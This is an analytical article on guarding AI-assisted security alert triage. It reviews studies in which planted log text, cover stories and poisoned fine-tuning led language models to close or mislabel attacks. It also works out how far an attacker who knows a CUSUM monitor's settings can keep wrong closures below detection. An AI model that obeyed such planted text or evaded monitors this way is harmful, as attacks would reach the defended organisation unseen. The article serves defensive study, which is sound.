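The simulation is modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. It has 200 employees with 343 devices, 23 services on 166 machines, and 35 kinds of log that record about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, such as using a stolen login to reach production systems, and harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. The simulator records which events belong to which attack, so every wrong closure can be identified. Most tests of the language models used two-day runs, with the first 12 hours set aside for the detectors to learn what was normal.

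Canale measures the share of attacks a detector finds within an alert budget, the number of false positives that analysts can handle in a day. It ranks alerts by score and counts the attacks found before false positives exceed ten a day. Without a budget, a noisy detector can look good. A set of 29 fixed patterns found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day, and within a budget of 100 it found 1%. The measure slightly overstates performance because it uses the true labels to choose the cut-off. When Canale set the recommended detectors' cut-off on three simulated periods and applied it to seven others, the detectors still found 71% of attacks but exceeded ten false positives a day in four of the seven.

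Ghifiardi (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, tested three methods on 74,909 real alerts that analysts had labelled, with a similar fixed limit on harmless escalations. All three stayed within the limit, and the best had a harmless-escalation fraction of 0.000. A system that escalated nothing would achieve the same figure, so it means little without the share of threats caught.

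### The model alone and behind limits

Canale first let the model decide on every alert and close any that it called benign with a confidence of at least 0.7. The detectors had found 39 of 73 attacks in this run. Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite each removed about 90% of the false positives. But Gemini 4 also closed every alert about 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%), and flash-lite did the same for 17 (44%). The models closed some alerts about other attacks too, but left at least one alert open for each of those attacks.

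The recommended system combines better detectors, a fast path, the risk limit and the confidence condition. Canale tested it on three simulated periods, then on three more generated after the design was final.

| Set-up | Attacks detected before the model | Attacks erased | False positives a day, before and after the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite alone | 39 of 73 | 17 | 32.7 → 2.7 |
| Gemini 4 alone | 39 of 73 | 12 | 32.7 → 3.3 |
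| Gemini 4 with limits, first three periods | 127 of 209 | 0 | 17.8 → 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 with limits, three fresh periods | 128 of 216 | 4 | 20.0 → 5.8 |

In the first three periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks would have reached analysts whatever the model answered. The other 25 depended on its verdict, and it erased none of them. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, zero losses in 25 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11%. The model erased four attacks in the fresh periods, which confirms that the earlier result was partly luck. The system still found 57% of all attacks in the fresh periods, compared with 61% in the first three.

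The system did much worse on attack types that Canale had set aside while tuning the detection rules. In the first three periods, it found 14 of 81 such attacks (17%), compared with 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types used for tuning. Gemini 4 changed neither number. The detectors had raised no alert for nearly all of the missed attacks, so the model never saw them and a limit on closures could not have helped.

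### How much the limits contributed

In the conclusion, Canale attributes the result to the policy that decides what the model may close. A breakdown in the same paper suggests that the detectors contributed more. With the better detectors and no limits, Gemini 4 erased only 4 of the 127 attacks. Adding the risk and confidence limits overrode 72 closures, which preserved those four attacks but added 2.5 false positives a day. Applying the risk limit before the model runs, rather than afterward, reduced calls to the model by 19% and changed no decisions.

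The detectors helped so much because they link related records. A suspicious event on a laptop also raises the risk assigned to its owner and to the services the owner uses, so an attack tends to produce several alerts. In the first three periods, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

Advance limits are more valuable with a poor model. One of the small models that Canale trained erased 22 of the 127 attacks without limits and 15 with them. That is still a bad result, but with the limits it could not have erased 102 of the attacks. Unlike charts and audits, limits guarantee a maximum loss, which a team can calculate before it installs a model and which holds even if the next update makes the model much worse.

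The simulation probably understates the burden that the limits would place on human reviewers. It has about 49 attacks a day among 200 employees, far more than a real company would see, so the high-risk alerts that go to people are mostly real attacks. In an ordinary SOC, most would be harmless. The simulated logs are also complete, which favours detectors that link records. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the detectors found simulated intruders only once with at most 100 false positives a day.

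### More work and outdated rules

Critics object first to the workload. In the earlier audit example, 100 risky closures a day contained four of the five missed attacks. Sending all 100 to people would raise the analysts' daily load from 400 alerts to 500. At ten minutes each, the extra alerts would take about 17 hours, twice as long as the 50 daily audits. But someone would see all four attacks on the day they happened, though a tired analyst might still close them. This benefit depends on knowing which closures are risky.

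Knowing this gets harder as the organisation changes. *REFINE* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese internet company Baidu and East China Normal University, argues that fixed rules and prompts can't keep up with a SOC's needs, because important machines, business activity and analysts' tolerance for risk all change quickly. For example, a rule that protects last year's payroll server doesn't protect its replacement. The system it describes keeps its written triage instructions current by revising them using the outcomes of real cases. But if analysts have been deferring to the AI, the analysts' mistakes could become part of the instructions.

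People can also widen the rules without meaning any harm. An engineer tired of a noisy backup job might add an exception for every script in its folder, and an intruder could later run a script from that folder. Someone facing a long queue might lower the confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 and forget to restore it. Each change makes sense to the person who makes it, but over a year such changes may let the model close far more alerts than anyone approved.

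### Monitoring the rules and exception lists

Supporters reply that rules change much less often than alerts arrive, so a team has time to examine every change. Tools for this already exist, such as Elastic's *Azure Alert Suppression Rule Created or Modified*, a ready-made detection rule for Microsoft's cloud, where suppression rules hide alerts that a team considers harmless. It searches the activity log every five minutes for new or modified suppression rules. Elastic warns that these "can be abused or mistakenly configured" and advises investigating any that an unfamiliar user has created.

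Elastic gives alerts about changes to closing rules a low severity by default. An AI system that may close low-severity alerts could therefore close a warning that someone had expanded the set of alerts it may close. The system should never be able to close alerts about these changes.

The team should log changes to the lists that many rules depend on, as well as changes to the rules themselves. If a rule closes alerts about addresses that belong to the company, anyone who adds an address to the company's inventory widens the rule without editing it. Each log entry should include the name of the person responsible and an expiry date for each exception. Before approving a change, the team can run the new rule on the past month's alerts to see how many more the system would have closed. If any of those additional alerts were confirmed attacks, the change is too broad.

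### What the limits leave to monitor

Advance limits make the closure rate easier to interpret. Suppose fixed queries close 1,200 of the example's 2,000 alerts, 300 go straight to people under the limits, and the model closes 400 of the remaining 500. The overall closure rate is still 80%, but the daily count of the model's own closures has a standard deviation of about 9 instead of 18. A rise of 18 closures a day is then two standard deviations, and a CUSUM detects it in about 4 days instead of 10. Closures by fixed queries need a separate chart because they change for different reasons, and an audit sample should cover both groups.

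The share of alerts that the model is allowed to close, here 500 out of 2,000, should also be charted, because it can grow even if nobody changes the rules. Canale found that without the device inventory, a laptop and its owner's account become two unrelated records, each with part of the evidence. Four signals of weight 0.5 on one record give a risk of 0.94, which sends the alert to a person. If the signals are split evenly between two records, each record has a risk of 0.75, and the model is allowed to close both alerts.

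Blocked closures are a new source of evidence. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their methods, so failed attempts can reveal an attack early. In triage, a sudden rise in "benign" verdicts on alerts that the model isn't allowed to close could mean that someone is testing planted text, or that an update has made the model more likely to miss real threats. The team can see this rise only if the model assesses those alerts. Canale's design doesn't send them to the model, which saves time and money, so a team that adopts it might send a small random share anyway and record the verdicts without acting on them.

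## Does manipulation show up in the totals?

Supporters of monitoring the closure rate expect a manipulated system to close noticeably more alerts than before. Supporters of audits and advance limits doubt this, because an intruder may need only a few wrong closures, or even one. The effect on the total depends on how often planted text works and how many alerts contain it, so a high success rate in an experiment doesn't settle the disagreement. For example, if planted text works nine times in ten and the intruder sets off ten alerts a day, it adds only nine closures a day.

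### Planted text and the "benign" label

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on invented security logs. Each test used 200 log entries, 120 recording attacks and 80 recording harmless activity. The researchers added text to each attack entry, in a field that an outsider could write to. They tested every combination of four kinds of text, four levels of defence and three tasks, for a total of 48 conditions.

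When the task was to label each entry, the model labelled none of the 120 attacks benign in response to direct orders to ignore earlier instructions or text made to look encoded. It could evidently recognise all of the attacks when the added text had no effect. Without defences, false claims of authority led the model to label 82 of the 120 attacks (68%) benign. Text that imitated the format of a finished verdict had a moderate effect on labels and a very large one on summaries.

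| Defence | False authority: labelled benign | Imitated verdict: labelled benign | Imitated verdict: summary compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 96% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 17% | 75% |
| Marked fields and a filter for suspicious phrases | 22% | 22% | 27% |
| Marked fields and a fixed set of answers | 33% | 16% | 38% |

The margin of error is 7 to 9 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. But adding a defence probably did raise the figure in the false-authority column from 15% to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model with few permitted answers gives more weight to a claim of authority. They didn't test that explanation, but a SOC shouldn't assume that every extra defence helps.

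Explicit downgrades made up less than 8% of attack entries in every labelling condition. When false authority worked, it mostly changed the label to benign rather than to a lower severity. A severity transition table would therefore not have shown most of these cases, but a count of "benign" labels would have included them.

In the experiment, that count would have revealed the attack immediately. If the model labelled the harmless entries correctly, benign labels rose from 80 to 162 out of 200, or from 40% to 81%. But 60% of the entries were attacks, a far higher share than in a real queue. With five attack alerts among the example SOC's 2,000, the same success rate would add three or four closures to the usual 1,600, an increase of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

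### Misleading summaries

Many systems also write a summary for an analyst or another AI agent. Pandey and Bhujang counted a summary as compromised if it followed the planted text, left out the attack or judged the activity harmless when the log contradicted this. Without defences, planted text that imitated a verdict compromised 96% of the summaries, yet the researchers recorded no explicit "benign" labels among them. They conclude that a monitor checking only for such labels would miss nearly all successful attacks on summaries.

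The zero may partly reflect how they counted. Their published example of a compromised summary says that the entry "has been classified as benign", so a full-text search might have caught some compromised summaries, though not those that leave the attack out.

The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes a larger test with a different target. A search tool picked log excerpts and passed them to a model, which summarised any suspicious activity. The planted text was meant to make the summary refer the reader to an attacker's email address. It did so in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%).

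Those successes would not have changed the closure rate. In one published example, the model correctly reports a critical anomaly but tells the analyst to contact the attacker about it. The alert stays open and the decision log looks normal, even though the model has sent the analyst to the wrong person.

Two of the nine conditions produced 290 of the 362 successes. Both used logs with only ten entries. The attack worked in 60.4% of runs when the poisoned entry was plainly worded and 55.6% when it was disguised as a security event. In 50-entry logs with a plainly worded poisoned entry, the models received the planted text every time but never followed it. The ten-entry results are probably the better guide to triage, where a model often reads a few records about a single alert. However, all five models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the figures may not hold for larger ones.

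### Fixed instructions and cover stories

Canale directly tested how planted text affects triage verdicts, using the simulated company from the previous section. In a paired test, each attack appeared once with planted text and once without, with everything else unchanged. The planted text was fixed, instruction-like strings in fields an attacker could write to.

When half of those fields contained planted text, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite read it in 13 cases and Gemini 4 in 7, but neither model closed a case because of it. When Canale filled every writable field in the attack's own events, flash-lite closed one case because of the text but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and called some malicious instead. About 10% of verdicts changed between runs anyway, so a single extra closure is weak evidence that the text had an effect.

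Attacks were more successful when Canale had another model write text for the same kinds of field and gave it the verdict so it could try again. The successful attempts were cover stories that explained the activity as something ordinary, such as planned maintenance, and contained no instructions. Telling a model to treat every field as data doesn't stop this, because the model can still use a false explanation as evidence.

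| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any planted text | 19 | 4 |
| Other cases, which the attacker then tried to get closed | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Closed within four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within eight attempts | 56% | not tested |

With the risk and confidence limits in place, the attacker's success rate fell to 30% against flash-lite after eight attempts and to 8% against Gemini 4 after four. The attacker also tried to erase seven attacks in the complete system and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of those attacks, but another alert stayed open for each.

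The attacker in this test saw the verdict after each attempt, an advantage few intruders would have. An intruder outside the SOC might have to guess the verdict from whether anyone reacts. But the attacking model was small, and a skilled person might write better cover stories.

Without any planted text, flash-lite closed 19 of the 46 cases, more than the 15 that the attacker added in eight attempts. A weaker model, an untrained one with 4 billion parameters, closed 85% of the same attack cases without planted text and 90–93% with it. The manipulation added few closures because the model was already closing most of them.

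### Why the success rates differ

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report a much higher success rate for planted text than Canale does. They tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them written by an attacker, and the planted text succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Combining input filters, stricter prompts and output checks reduced this to 8.4%. Planted text worked 76.4% of the time even when it was split across several log entries to get past filters that examine one entry at a time.

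The choice of model explains some of the gap. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave eight models the same set of poisoned cloud logs and measured how often each ran a command an attacker had planted. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Running a command is a different failure from closing an alert, but the same text can be harmless to one model and effective against another.

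Results also go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, built from earlier published findings, predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time, but the real model followed none of them when labelling. A SOC therefore can't rely on old figures, whether alarming or reassuring, and should retest its own system after each model update.

The results also depend on the task. Karanjai and colleagues tested attacks with four aims: concealing activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output. Only concealment would directly produce wrong closures, so 83.4% is not a closure rate. Attacks were also harder to recognise in some tests than in others. GPT-4o-mini recognised every attack entry in the labelling test when the added text had no effect, whereas the models in Canale's test often failed to recognise an attack even without interference. A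 cover story is more likely to work when the case is already doubtful.

Finally, some attackers put in more effort than others. Canale's fixed strings failed where repeated attempts succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) found that smaller models complied with planted text from the web at most 8% of the time, and less often when the input preserved the page's structure. Logging software may also shorten or reformat text in a security log before it reaches the model, so *Poisoning the SOC* (Seymour), a poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, tested which fields carry planted text through a real company's systems to its AI agents.

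Canale's percentages differ from Pandey and Bhujang's, but the two studies found a similar pattern. Blunt orders almost always failed to get an attack labelled benign or closed, while text that gave the model a reason to consider the activity legitimate worked more often. Neither study is evidence that manipulation must produce many closures.

### Attempts that lower the closure rate

Failed manipulation can lower the closure rate. In Canale's test of the persistent attacker, 85% of attempts against flash-lite and 81% against Gemini 4 ended with a "malicious" verdict. If each attempt produces its own alert, the SOC receives several escalations for every wrong closure. Those escalations are more useful for detecting manipulation than the total, particularly when a "benign" verdict follows several "malicious" ones for the same machine.

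An attacker can also try to stop the model from reaching any verdict. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes how the security company Tracebit used this method for defence. Tracebit planted short texts among decoy passwords to trigger safety refusals in AI agents attacking a simulated company. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it. The test shows that planted text can stop a much stronger model than those in the summary tests, though it didn't involve triage.

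If a triage model refused in the same way, a workflow like Elastic's would open a case instead of closing the alert. Refusals would reduce closures and give analysts more work. They would be easier to detect than wrong closures if the SOC counted them separately. Suppose the example system normally fails to reach a verdict on 20 alerts a day. If failures are independent, that count has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so 20 extra failures in a day would be well outside the normal range. Twenty extra closures would be barely more than one standard deviation above the normal number of closures.

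### Manipulation that is already in the baseline

A chart can detect only changes that happen after the team records its baseline. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, consider a model altered before the SOC installs it. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on 1,100 invented alerts, including 100 in which one user's malicious activity was labeled "benign".

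Both altered models then called every malicious test alert from that user benign. Of the versions trained without the false labels, Llama called 20% of those alerts benign and Qwen 71%. The altered models scored 82.7% on the general test, up from about 18% for the untrained ones, so a buyer could have mistaken them for an improvement. If a SOC installed such a model and then recorded its baseline, the closures for that user would look normal from the first day.

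The fault may not have been confined to one user. Untrained Qwen called none of that user's attacks benign and scored 17.3% on the general test. A model that called every alert malicious would get that score if 17.3% of the alerts were malicious. A model that called every alert benign would then score 82.7%, exactly what both altered models scored. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how often the altered models missed other users' attacks, so these models may have called every alert benign.

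Comparing a new model's closure rate with that of the model it replaced would immediately reveal if the new model closed every alert, but not if it ignored only one user's attacks, unless that user set off a large share of the alerts. A SOC can reduce the risk of missing such a selective failure by running both models before the switch on the same set of alerts with known answers, with the attacks spread over many users and machines.

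### How the size of the attack affects the delay

Suppose the example system starts wrongly closing a fixed number of attack alerts each day that it would previously have escalated. The daily number of alerts stays at 2,000, so each wrong closure adds one to the usual 1,600 closures. A CUSUM tuned to detect exactly this rise gives one false alarm a year. Separately, analysts audit 50 randomly chosen closures a day and recognise any wrong ones among them.

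A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the CUSUM's performance:

days between false alarms ≈ 2 × (e^x − x − 1) / d²

average delay in days ≈ 2 × (e^(−x) + x − 1) / d²

Here d is the change in standard deviations, and x is d times the sum of the threshold, also in standard deviations, and 1.166. The 1.166 corrects for checking once a day instead of continuously. For five wrong closures a day, the calculation goes as follows:

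1. The change d is 5/17.9, or 0.28 standard deviations, so 2/d² is 25.6.
2. An interval of 365 days between false alarms requires 25.6 × (e^x − x − 1) = 365, which gives x ≈ 2.9.
3. The average delay is 25.6 × (0.055 + 2.9 − 1), or about 50 days.

The corresponding threshold is 9.2 standard deviations, or about 165 closures, with a daily allowance of 2.5 closures. The audit draws its first wrong closure after about 7 days on average, as calculated earlier.

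The table gives the same comparison for other attack sizes. It also shows the CUSUM's delay if the true standard deviation is 54, the earlier example of more realistic traffic. The shortest CUSUM delays are rounded because the approximation is less accurate for very large changes.

| Wrong closures a day | Change in standard deviations | CUSUM delay | CUSUM delay if the deviation is 54 | Audit delay |
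|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 200 days | 290 days | 32 days |
| 5 | 0.28 | 50 days | 146 days | 7 days |
| 50 | 2.8 | under 2 days | 10 days | 1.3 days |
| 200 | 11.2 | 1 day | about 1 day | 1 day |

On average, the CUSUM takes 200 days to detect one wrong closure a day, and it gives a false alarm every 365 days when nothing is wrong. An investigator would therefore have little reason to think a warning was real.

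The figures for small attacks are also optimistic, because nobody knows the size of an attack in advance. With the same false-alarm limit, a CUSUM tuned to a rise of 18 closures a day would take about 70 days to detect a rise of five a day. The audit figures are optimistic because reviewers miss some attacks.

The table also assumes that the attack alerts replace others in the queue, but an intruder's activity usually creates new ones. If 50 new attack alerts arrive on top of the 2,000 and the system closes them all, closures rise by 50. The system would normally close 40 of any 50 alerts, so the closure rate reflects an excess of only 10. A CUSUM on the rate then takes about 20 days to detect this instead of under 2, and with five new alerts it takes about 200 days. A chart of the closure count would still show the full increase, but it would also react to every harmless change in the number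 of alerts.

The chart and the audit detect large attacks about equally fast, but the chart takes far less work. The audit detects small attacks much faster. It also gives the analyst a specific alert to check for planted text, whereas a chart's warning gives only a date and an amount. A mistake found in the audit may still have nothing to do with manipulation, since an unattacked system makes mistakes too.

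### Which attacks the totals can reveal

Totals can reveal manipulation that affects dozens of alerts a day and continues for days. Text planted in a widely used web address or email template could affect that many alerts, as could an altered instruction that changes every verdict. Charting the totals is worthwhile because it takes little effort and can expose such attacks.

Smaller attacks can also stand out if they repeatedly affect the same group. Suppose all five wrong closures fall under one detection rule that normally has eight closures a day. Suppose also that the SOC keeps a separate CUSUM of closures for each of its 200 rules and accepts only one false alarm a year in total. If closures under a rule occur independently, the SOC would detect the change in about 8 days, close to the audit's 7 days. The advantage disappears if the five closures are spread over five rules.

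Totals cannot reveal the wrongful closure of a single important alert. The closure raises that day's count by only one-eighteenth of a standard deviation. On a Shewhart chart that signals only rises and gives one false alarm a year, this increases the chance of a warning that day from 0.27% to 0.32%. The audit has only about a 3% chance of including that alert. The only measure that offers much protection against this kind of attack is a limit that sends the alert to a person regardless of the model's output, and it works only if someone identified that kind of alert as important beforehand.

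There appears to be no published incident in which a change in closure or downgrade totals revealed that someone was manipulating an AI triage system. Attackers do try to manipulate AI security tools, however. Help Net Security reports that malware authors plant text to make AI analysis tools declare their programs harmless. The Indian Express' *What is context bombing, a new AI defence technique* describes malware, found by the security firm Socket, with text meant to shut down AI-assisted analysis, and a similar prototype found by Check Point. In both accounts, security researchers found the malware, and neither mentions an unusual count of verdicts. The lack of a published success is only weak evidence against monitoring totals, because AI triage is still new and companies have little reason to publicise how they caught an intruder.

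## What can an attacker who knows the monitor hide?

The detection delays in the last section assume that the attacker ignores the monitor. An attacker who has read the SOC's internal documents may know that the team accepts one false alarm a year, and could keep wrong closures rare enough to look like ordinary variation. A chart that adds up small deviations in the closure rate will eventually detect any lasting change of fixed size. But waiting longer doesn't help if the attacker makes the change smaller whenever the team adjusts the monitor to raise fewer false alarms.

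### How fast any monitor can detect a fixed change

A monitor can always react faster by giving more false alarms, so a fair comparison has to fix how often those occur. The statistician Gary Lorden therefore asked which monitor has the shortest average delay among all those that average at least γ days between false alarms. He judged each monitor by its worst case, with the least favourable starting day for the change and the least favourable counts before it. When γ is large, the best worst-case delay is approximately:

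delay ≈ ln γ / D

In the example SOC, γ is 365 days. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare severity tables. Here it measures how much daily counts after the change differ from those before it. When counts are normally distributed and only their average shifts, D is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. A lasting rise of 18 closures a day is a shift of one standard deviation, so D is 0.5 and the formula gives 5.9/0.5, or about 12 days.

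The formula reflects how a CUSUM accumulates evidence. In its general form, a CUSUM divides the probability of each day's count after the change by its probability without the change, then adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. For normally distributed counts, this amounts to the rule given earlier, which subtracts the baseline and an allowance of half the change. After the change, the total grows by D a day on average. Without a change, it tends to fall, and the chance that a run of high counts raises it by h shrinks roughly as e^(−h). Spacing false alarms γ days apart therefore requires a threshold of around ln γ, which the total takes about ln γ / D days to reach after the change.

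The mathematician George Moustakides later proved that the CUSUM solves Lorden's problem exactly (recounted in Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026, *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*). No other monitor of the same data has a shorter worst-case delay for the same false-alarm interval. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that the team built the CUSUM for the change that actually occurs.

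Detection delay grows roughly with the logarithm of γ, the average time between false alarms. Reducing false alarms from one a year to one in ten years therefore lengthens the average delay in detecting a rise of 18 closures a day from 8.5 days to only about 13. Lorden's formula gives 12 days instead of 8.5 because it is accurate only for very large γ. If attackers could only make changes of a fixed size, a team could make false alarms very rare with little added delay.

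### A change that shrinks to fit the monitor

Lorden's formula holds D fixed while γ grows, and it is inaccurate when D is very small. A rise of 1.3 closures a day has a D of about 1/365, so the formula gives a delay of nearly six years. That can't be right, because the monitor gives a warning every 365 days on average even if nothing changes.

The formula no longer holds when an attacker knows γ and makes a smaller change as γ increases. Ramtin and colleagues derived a replacement that depends on γ multiplied by D. This product is the total evidence that the change would supply during an average interval between false alarms.

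| What happens to γD as γ grows | Best worst-case delay |
|---|---|
| It grows without limit | About ln(γD) / D |
| It settles at some positive number | A fixed fraction of γ |
| It shrinks to zero | About γ |

The attacker therefore has to keep γD bounded. In the last two rows of the table, the delay is proportional to γ, and Ramtin and colleagues call such an attacker covert. If the team halves the false alarm rate and the attacker adjusts, the delay doubles. If the attacker did not adjust, the delay would grow more slowly than γ, and eventually only logarithmically. When γD is around 1 or less, chance produces about as much apparent evidence of an attack between false alarms as a real attack does, and no calculation on the same counts can quickly tell the two apart.

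Checking more often doesn't remove the limit. The same researchers had already found this limit for a monitor that watches continuously, in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025). They modelled the data as a continuous random path whose average direction shifts slightly when the attack begins. An hourly chart has 24 times as many readings as a daily one, but each reading contains correspondingly less evidence.

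### The limit in the example SOC

For the continuous model, the delay and the false-alarm interval have exact formulas at any γ, so the example can use 365 days directly. They have the same form as Siegmund's approximation in the last section, with x standing for the threshold. Setting γD to 1 gives:

1. D is 1/365, so the shift is √(2/365), or 0.074 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 17.9 closures, that is about 1.3 extra closures a day.
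2. One false alarm a year requires 365 × (e^x − x − 1) = 365, which gives x ≈ 1.15.
3. The average delay is 365 × (e^(−x) + x − 1), or about 169 days.

The system wrongly closes about 224 alerts on average before the warning. The warning is weak evidence of an attack, because warnings come only about twice as often during the attack as they do without it. The 169-day delay also assumes a CUSUM designed for a rise of exactly 1.3 closures a day. A CUSUM designed for a rise of 18, with the same false-alarm interval, would take about 220 days to give a warning.

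Detection slows gradually as the change gets smaller, with no sudden jump in delay at 1.3 closures a day, and γD = 1 is a convenient cutoff for calling the chart no longer useful. A team may prefer to choose the delay it can accept and calculate the minimum detectable change, which is the smallest lasting rise that the chart detects within that time on average. The table gives this change for a perfectly tuned CUSUM with one false alarm a year, first using the standard deviation from the binomial formula and then using the larger one that real traffic may have.

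| Acceptable average delay | Minimum detectable rise a day, deviation of 18 | Minimum detectable rise a day, deviation of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 20 closures | 61 closures |
| 30 days | 7.5 closures | 23 closures |
| 90 days | 2.9 closures | 8.8 closures |
| 169 days | 1.3 closures | 4 closures |

Even under ideal conditions, this chart won't protect a team that can't accept five wrongly closed attacks a day for a month, as the second row shows.

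The limit on the daily number of wrong closures also limits the total. Multiplying each rise by its delay gives the average number of wrong closures before a warning. Among changes that take weeks to detect, this average never exceeds about 260 when the standard deviation is 18, or about 790 when it is 54. In both papers, the largest total an attacker can hide grows with the square root of γ, the average time between false alarms. Accepting four false alarms a year instead of one would therefore halve that total, to about 130 when the standard deviation is 18.

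### More alerts hide more, but not in proportion

If alerts are independent, doubling a SOC's volume from 2,000 to 4,000 alerts a day multiplies the number of wrong closures an attacker can hide by only the square root of two. The standard deviation rises from 17.9 to 25.3 closures, so the number hidden at the limit rises from 1.3 a day to 1.9. As a share of all alerts, it falls from about one in 1,500 to one in 2,100.

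Real traffic is less favourable to the defender because the underlying closure rate varies from day to day. If that rate has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, as in the earlier example, the variation in the daily count grows almost in proportion to the number of alerts. The limit is then about 4 wrong closures a day at 2,000 alerts and 37 at 20,000. If alerts were independent, the limit at 20,000 would be about 4. A large SOC therefore gains much more than a small one from separate weekday and weekend baselines and from anything else that explains the day-to-day variation.

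### What the theorems assume

The 2025 paper proves its results for the continuous random path, and the 2026 paper proves its results for normally distributed readings whose average or spread changes and for exponentially distributed readings, a common model for waiting times. A remark in the 2026 paper extends the results to readings that can take only a limited set of values. That should include a daily count of closures, which can't exceed the number of alerts, although the paper doesn't work through such a case. All of these results assume independent readings, and alerts that arrive in clusters over several days violate that assumption.

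The theory also assumes that the attacker knows γ and can set the size of the change precisely. An intruder who plants text in alerts has much less control, because most attempts may fail, as they did in Canale's test, and lead to escalations that an analyst could notice.

An attacker who doesn't know γ can still avoid detection, however, by causing just one wrong closure a month, which is far below the limit for any plausible setting. Knowing the settings matters to an attacker who wants as many wrong closures as possible without triggering a warning.

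The limit applies to one series of numbers, and the team can choose what to count. Suppose all 1.3 extra closures a day fall under a single detection rule that normally has eight. If the SOC runs a CUSUM for each of 200 such rules and accepts one false alarm a year in total, it detects the change in about 75 days instead of 169, because the rule's own count varies less than the total, which makes D much larger. An attacker can remove this advantage by spreading the closures over many rules, but must then find alerts under each rule that the attacker can get the model to close.

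### Changes that come and go, and baselines that adapt

The theorems cover a change that starts once and then stays constant. An intermittent change can be harder for a CUSUM to detect, because the total falls back towards zero on normal days. A slow change can also be missed if the baseline is rolling, because the baseline shifts with it.

Researchers recognised the second problem long before AI triage existed. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied a simple detector of unusual web traffic that flags anything too far from the average of past data and updates that average as new data arrives. They assumed the attacker knows the method and can add data but can't alter existing data. They called the attack poisoning, because the added data gradually moves the average until something harmful looks normal.

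How hard it is to shift the detector's average depends on how much past data the detector keeps. Kloft and Laskov showed that if it keeps only a fixed number of recent data points, the amount of data the attacker must add grows only in proportion to how far the average has to move. Nelson and Joseph had earlier found that the amount grows exponentially with that distance if the detector keeps all past data. But such a detector also adapts very slowly to legitimate change, and following legitimate change is the reason for updating the baseline.

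Kloft and Laskov also found conditions that strictly limit what poisoning can achieve, however long it goes on. One is that the attacker supplies only a limited share of the data. Another is that the attack can cause only a limited rate of false alarms, for example because operators would step in if the shifted detector flagged too much normal traffic. Tests on recorded web traffic and real exploits supported both results. Based on the first condition, a SOC might limit how much any one machine, sender or customer can contribute to the baseline used for triage. This is an inference from a different kind of detector, and the SOC would have to test it on its own data.

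### Frozen reference periods

The most direct defence against a creeping baseline is a second chart with a fixed baseline. Suppose the number of alerts the system closes per day rises by one each week, so that after half a year it is 26 higher than at the start. If the team recalculates the baseline every week from the previous four weeks, the baseline rises too, and the chart never shows an excess of more than 2.5 closures a day. Against a fixed baseline, the excess keeps growing, and a standard CUSUM would usually give a warning within three months.

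Deciding when to replace the frozen baseline deserves as much care as changing the rules on what the AI may close. If analysts reset the baseline whenever the chart becomes a nuisance, it is effectively a rolling baseline.

A monitor with a frozen baseline can still miss changes. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) compared monitors that check recent data against a fixed reference period, a growing one, or one that moves along with the data. They proved that each type misses certain patterns of change, and in simulations with 500 runs per combination, the misses matched the theory with one exception. The growing reference period had the smallest blind spot in theory, which agrees with the earlier finding about unlimited memory, but it also missed some changes when data was limited.

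### Several time scales at once

Because monitors have different blind spots, one can detect changes that another misses. Hinder and colleagues show that a change escapes a combination of monitors only if it escapes every one of them. They consider such changes a serious problem but add that these may be numerically unstable, which could make them harder to exploit on noisy data than the theory suggests.

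The time scale also determines which harmless changes the monitor filters out. In one example, the researchers looked for a leak in a drinking-water network by comparing pressure readings from consecutive periods. With one-day periods, the monitor detected weekend changes in water use, whereas with one-week periods, the weekly pattern cancelled out and the monitor mainly detected the leak. A SOC that compares each week's closures with the previous week's also cancels out weekly patterns, but it could miss a change that repeats every week, so it also needs a chart with a different time scale.

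The closest thing to a direct test against a careful attacker comes from electricity grids. Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, simulated attacks on a small power network with 23 meters. They combined a CUSUM with a Shewhart test, which looked for a single extreme reading, and a chi-squared test, which compared the last 80 readings with their normal distribution. The system gave a warning as soon as any of the three did.

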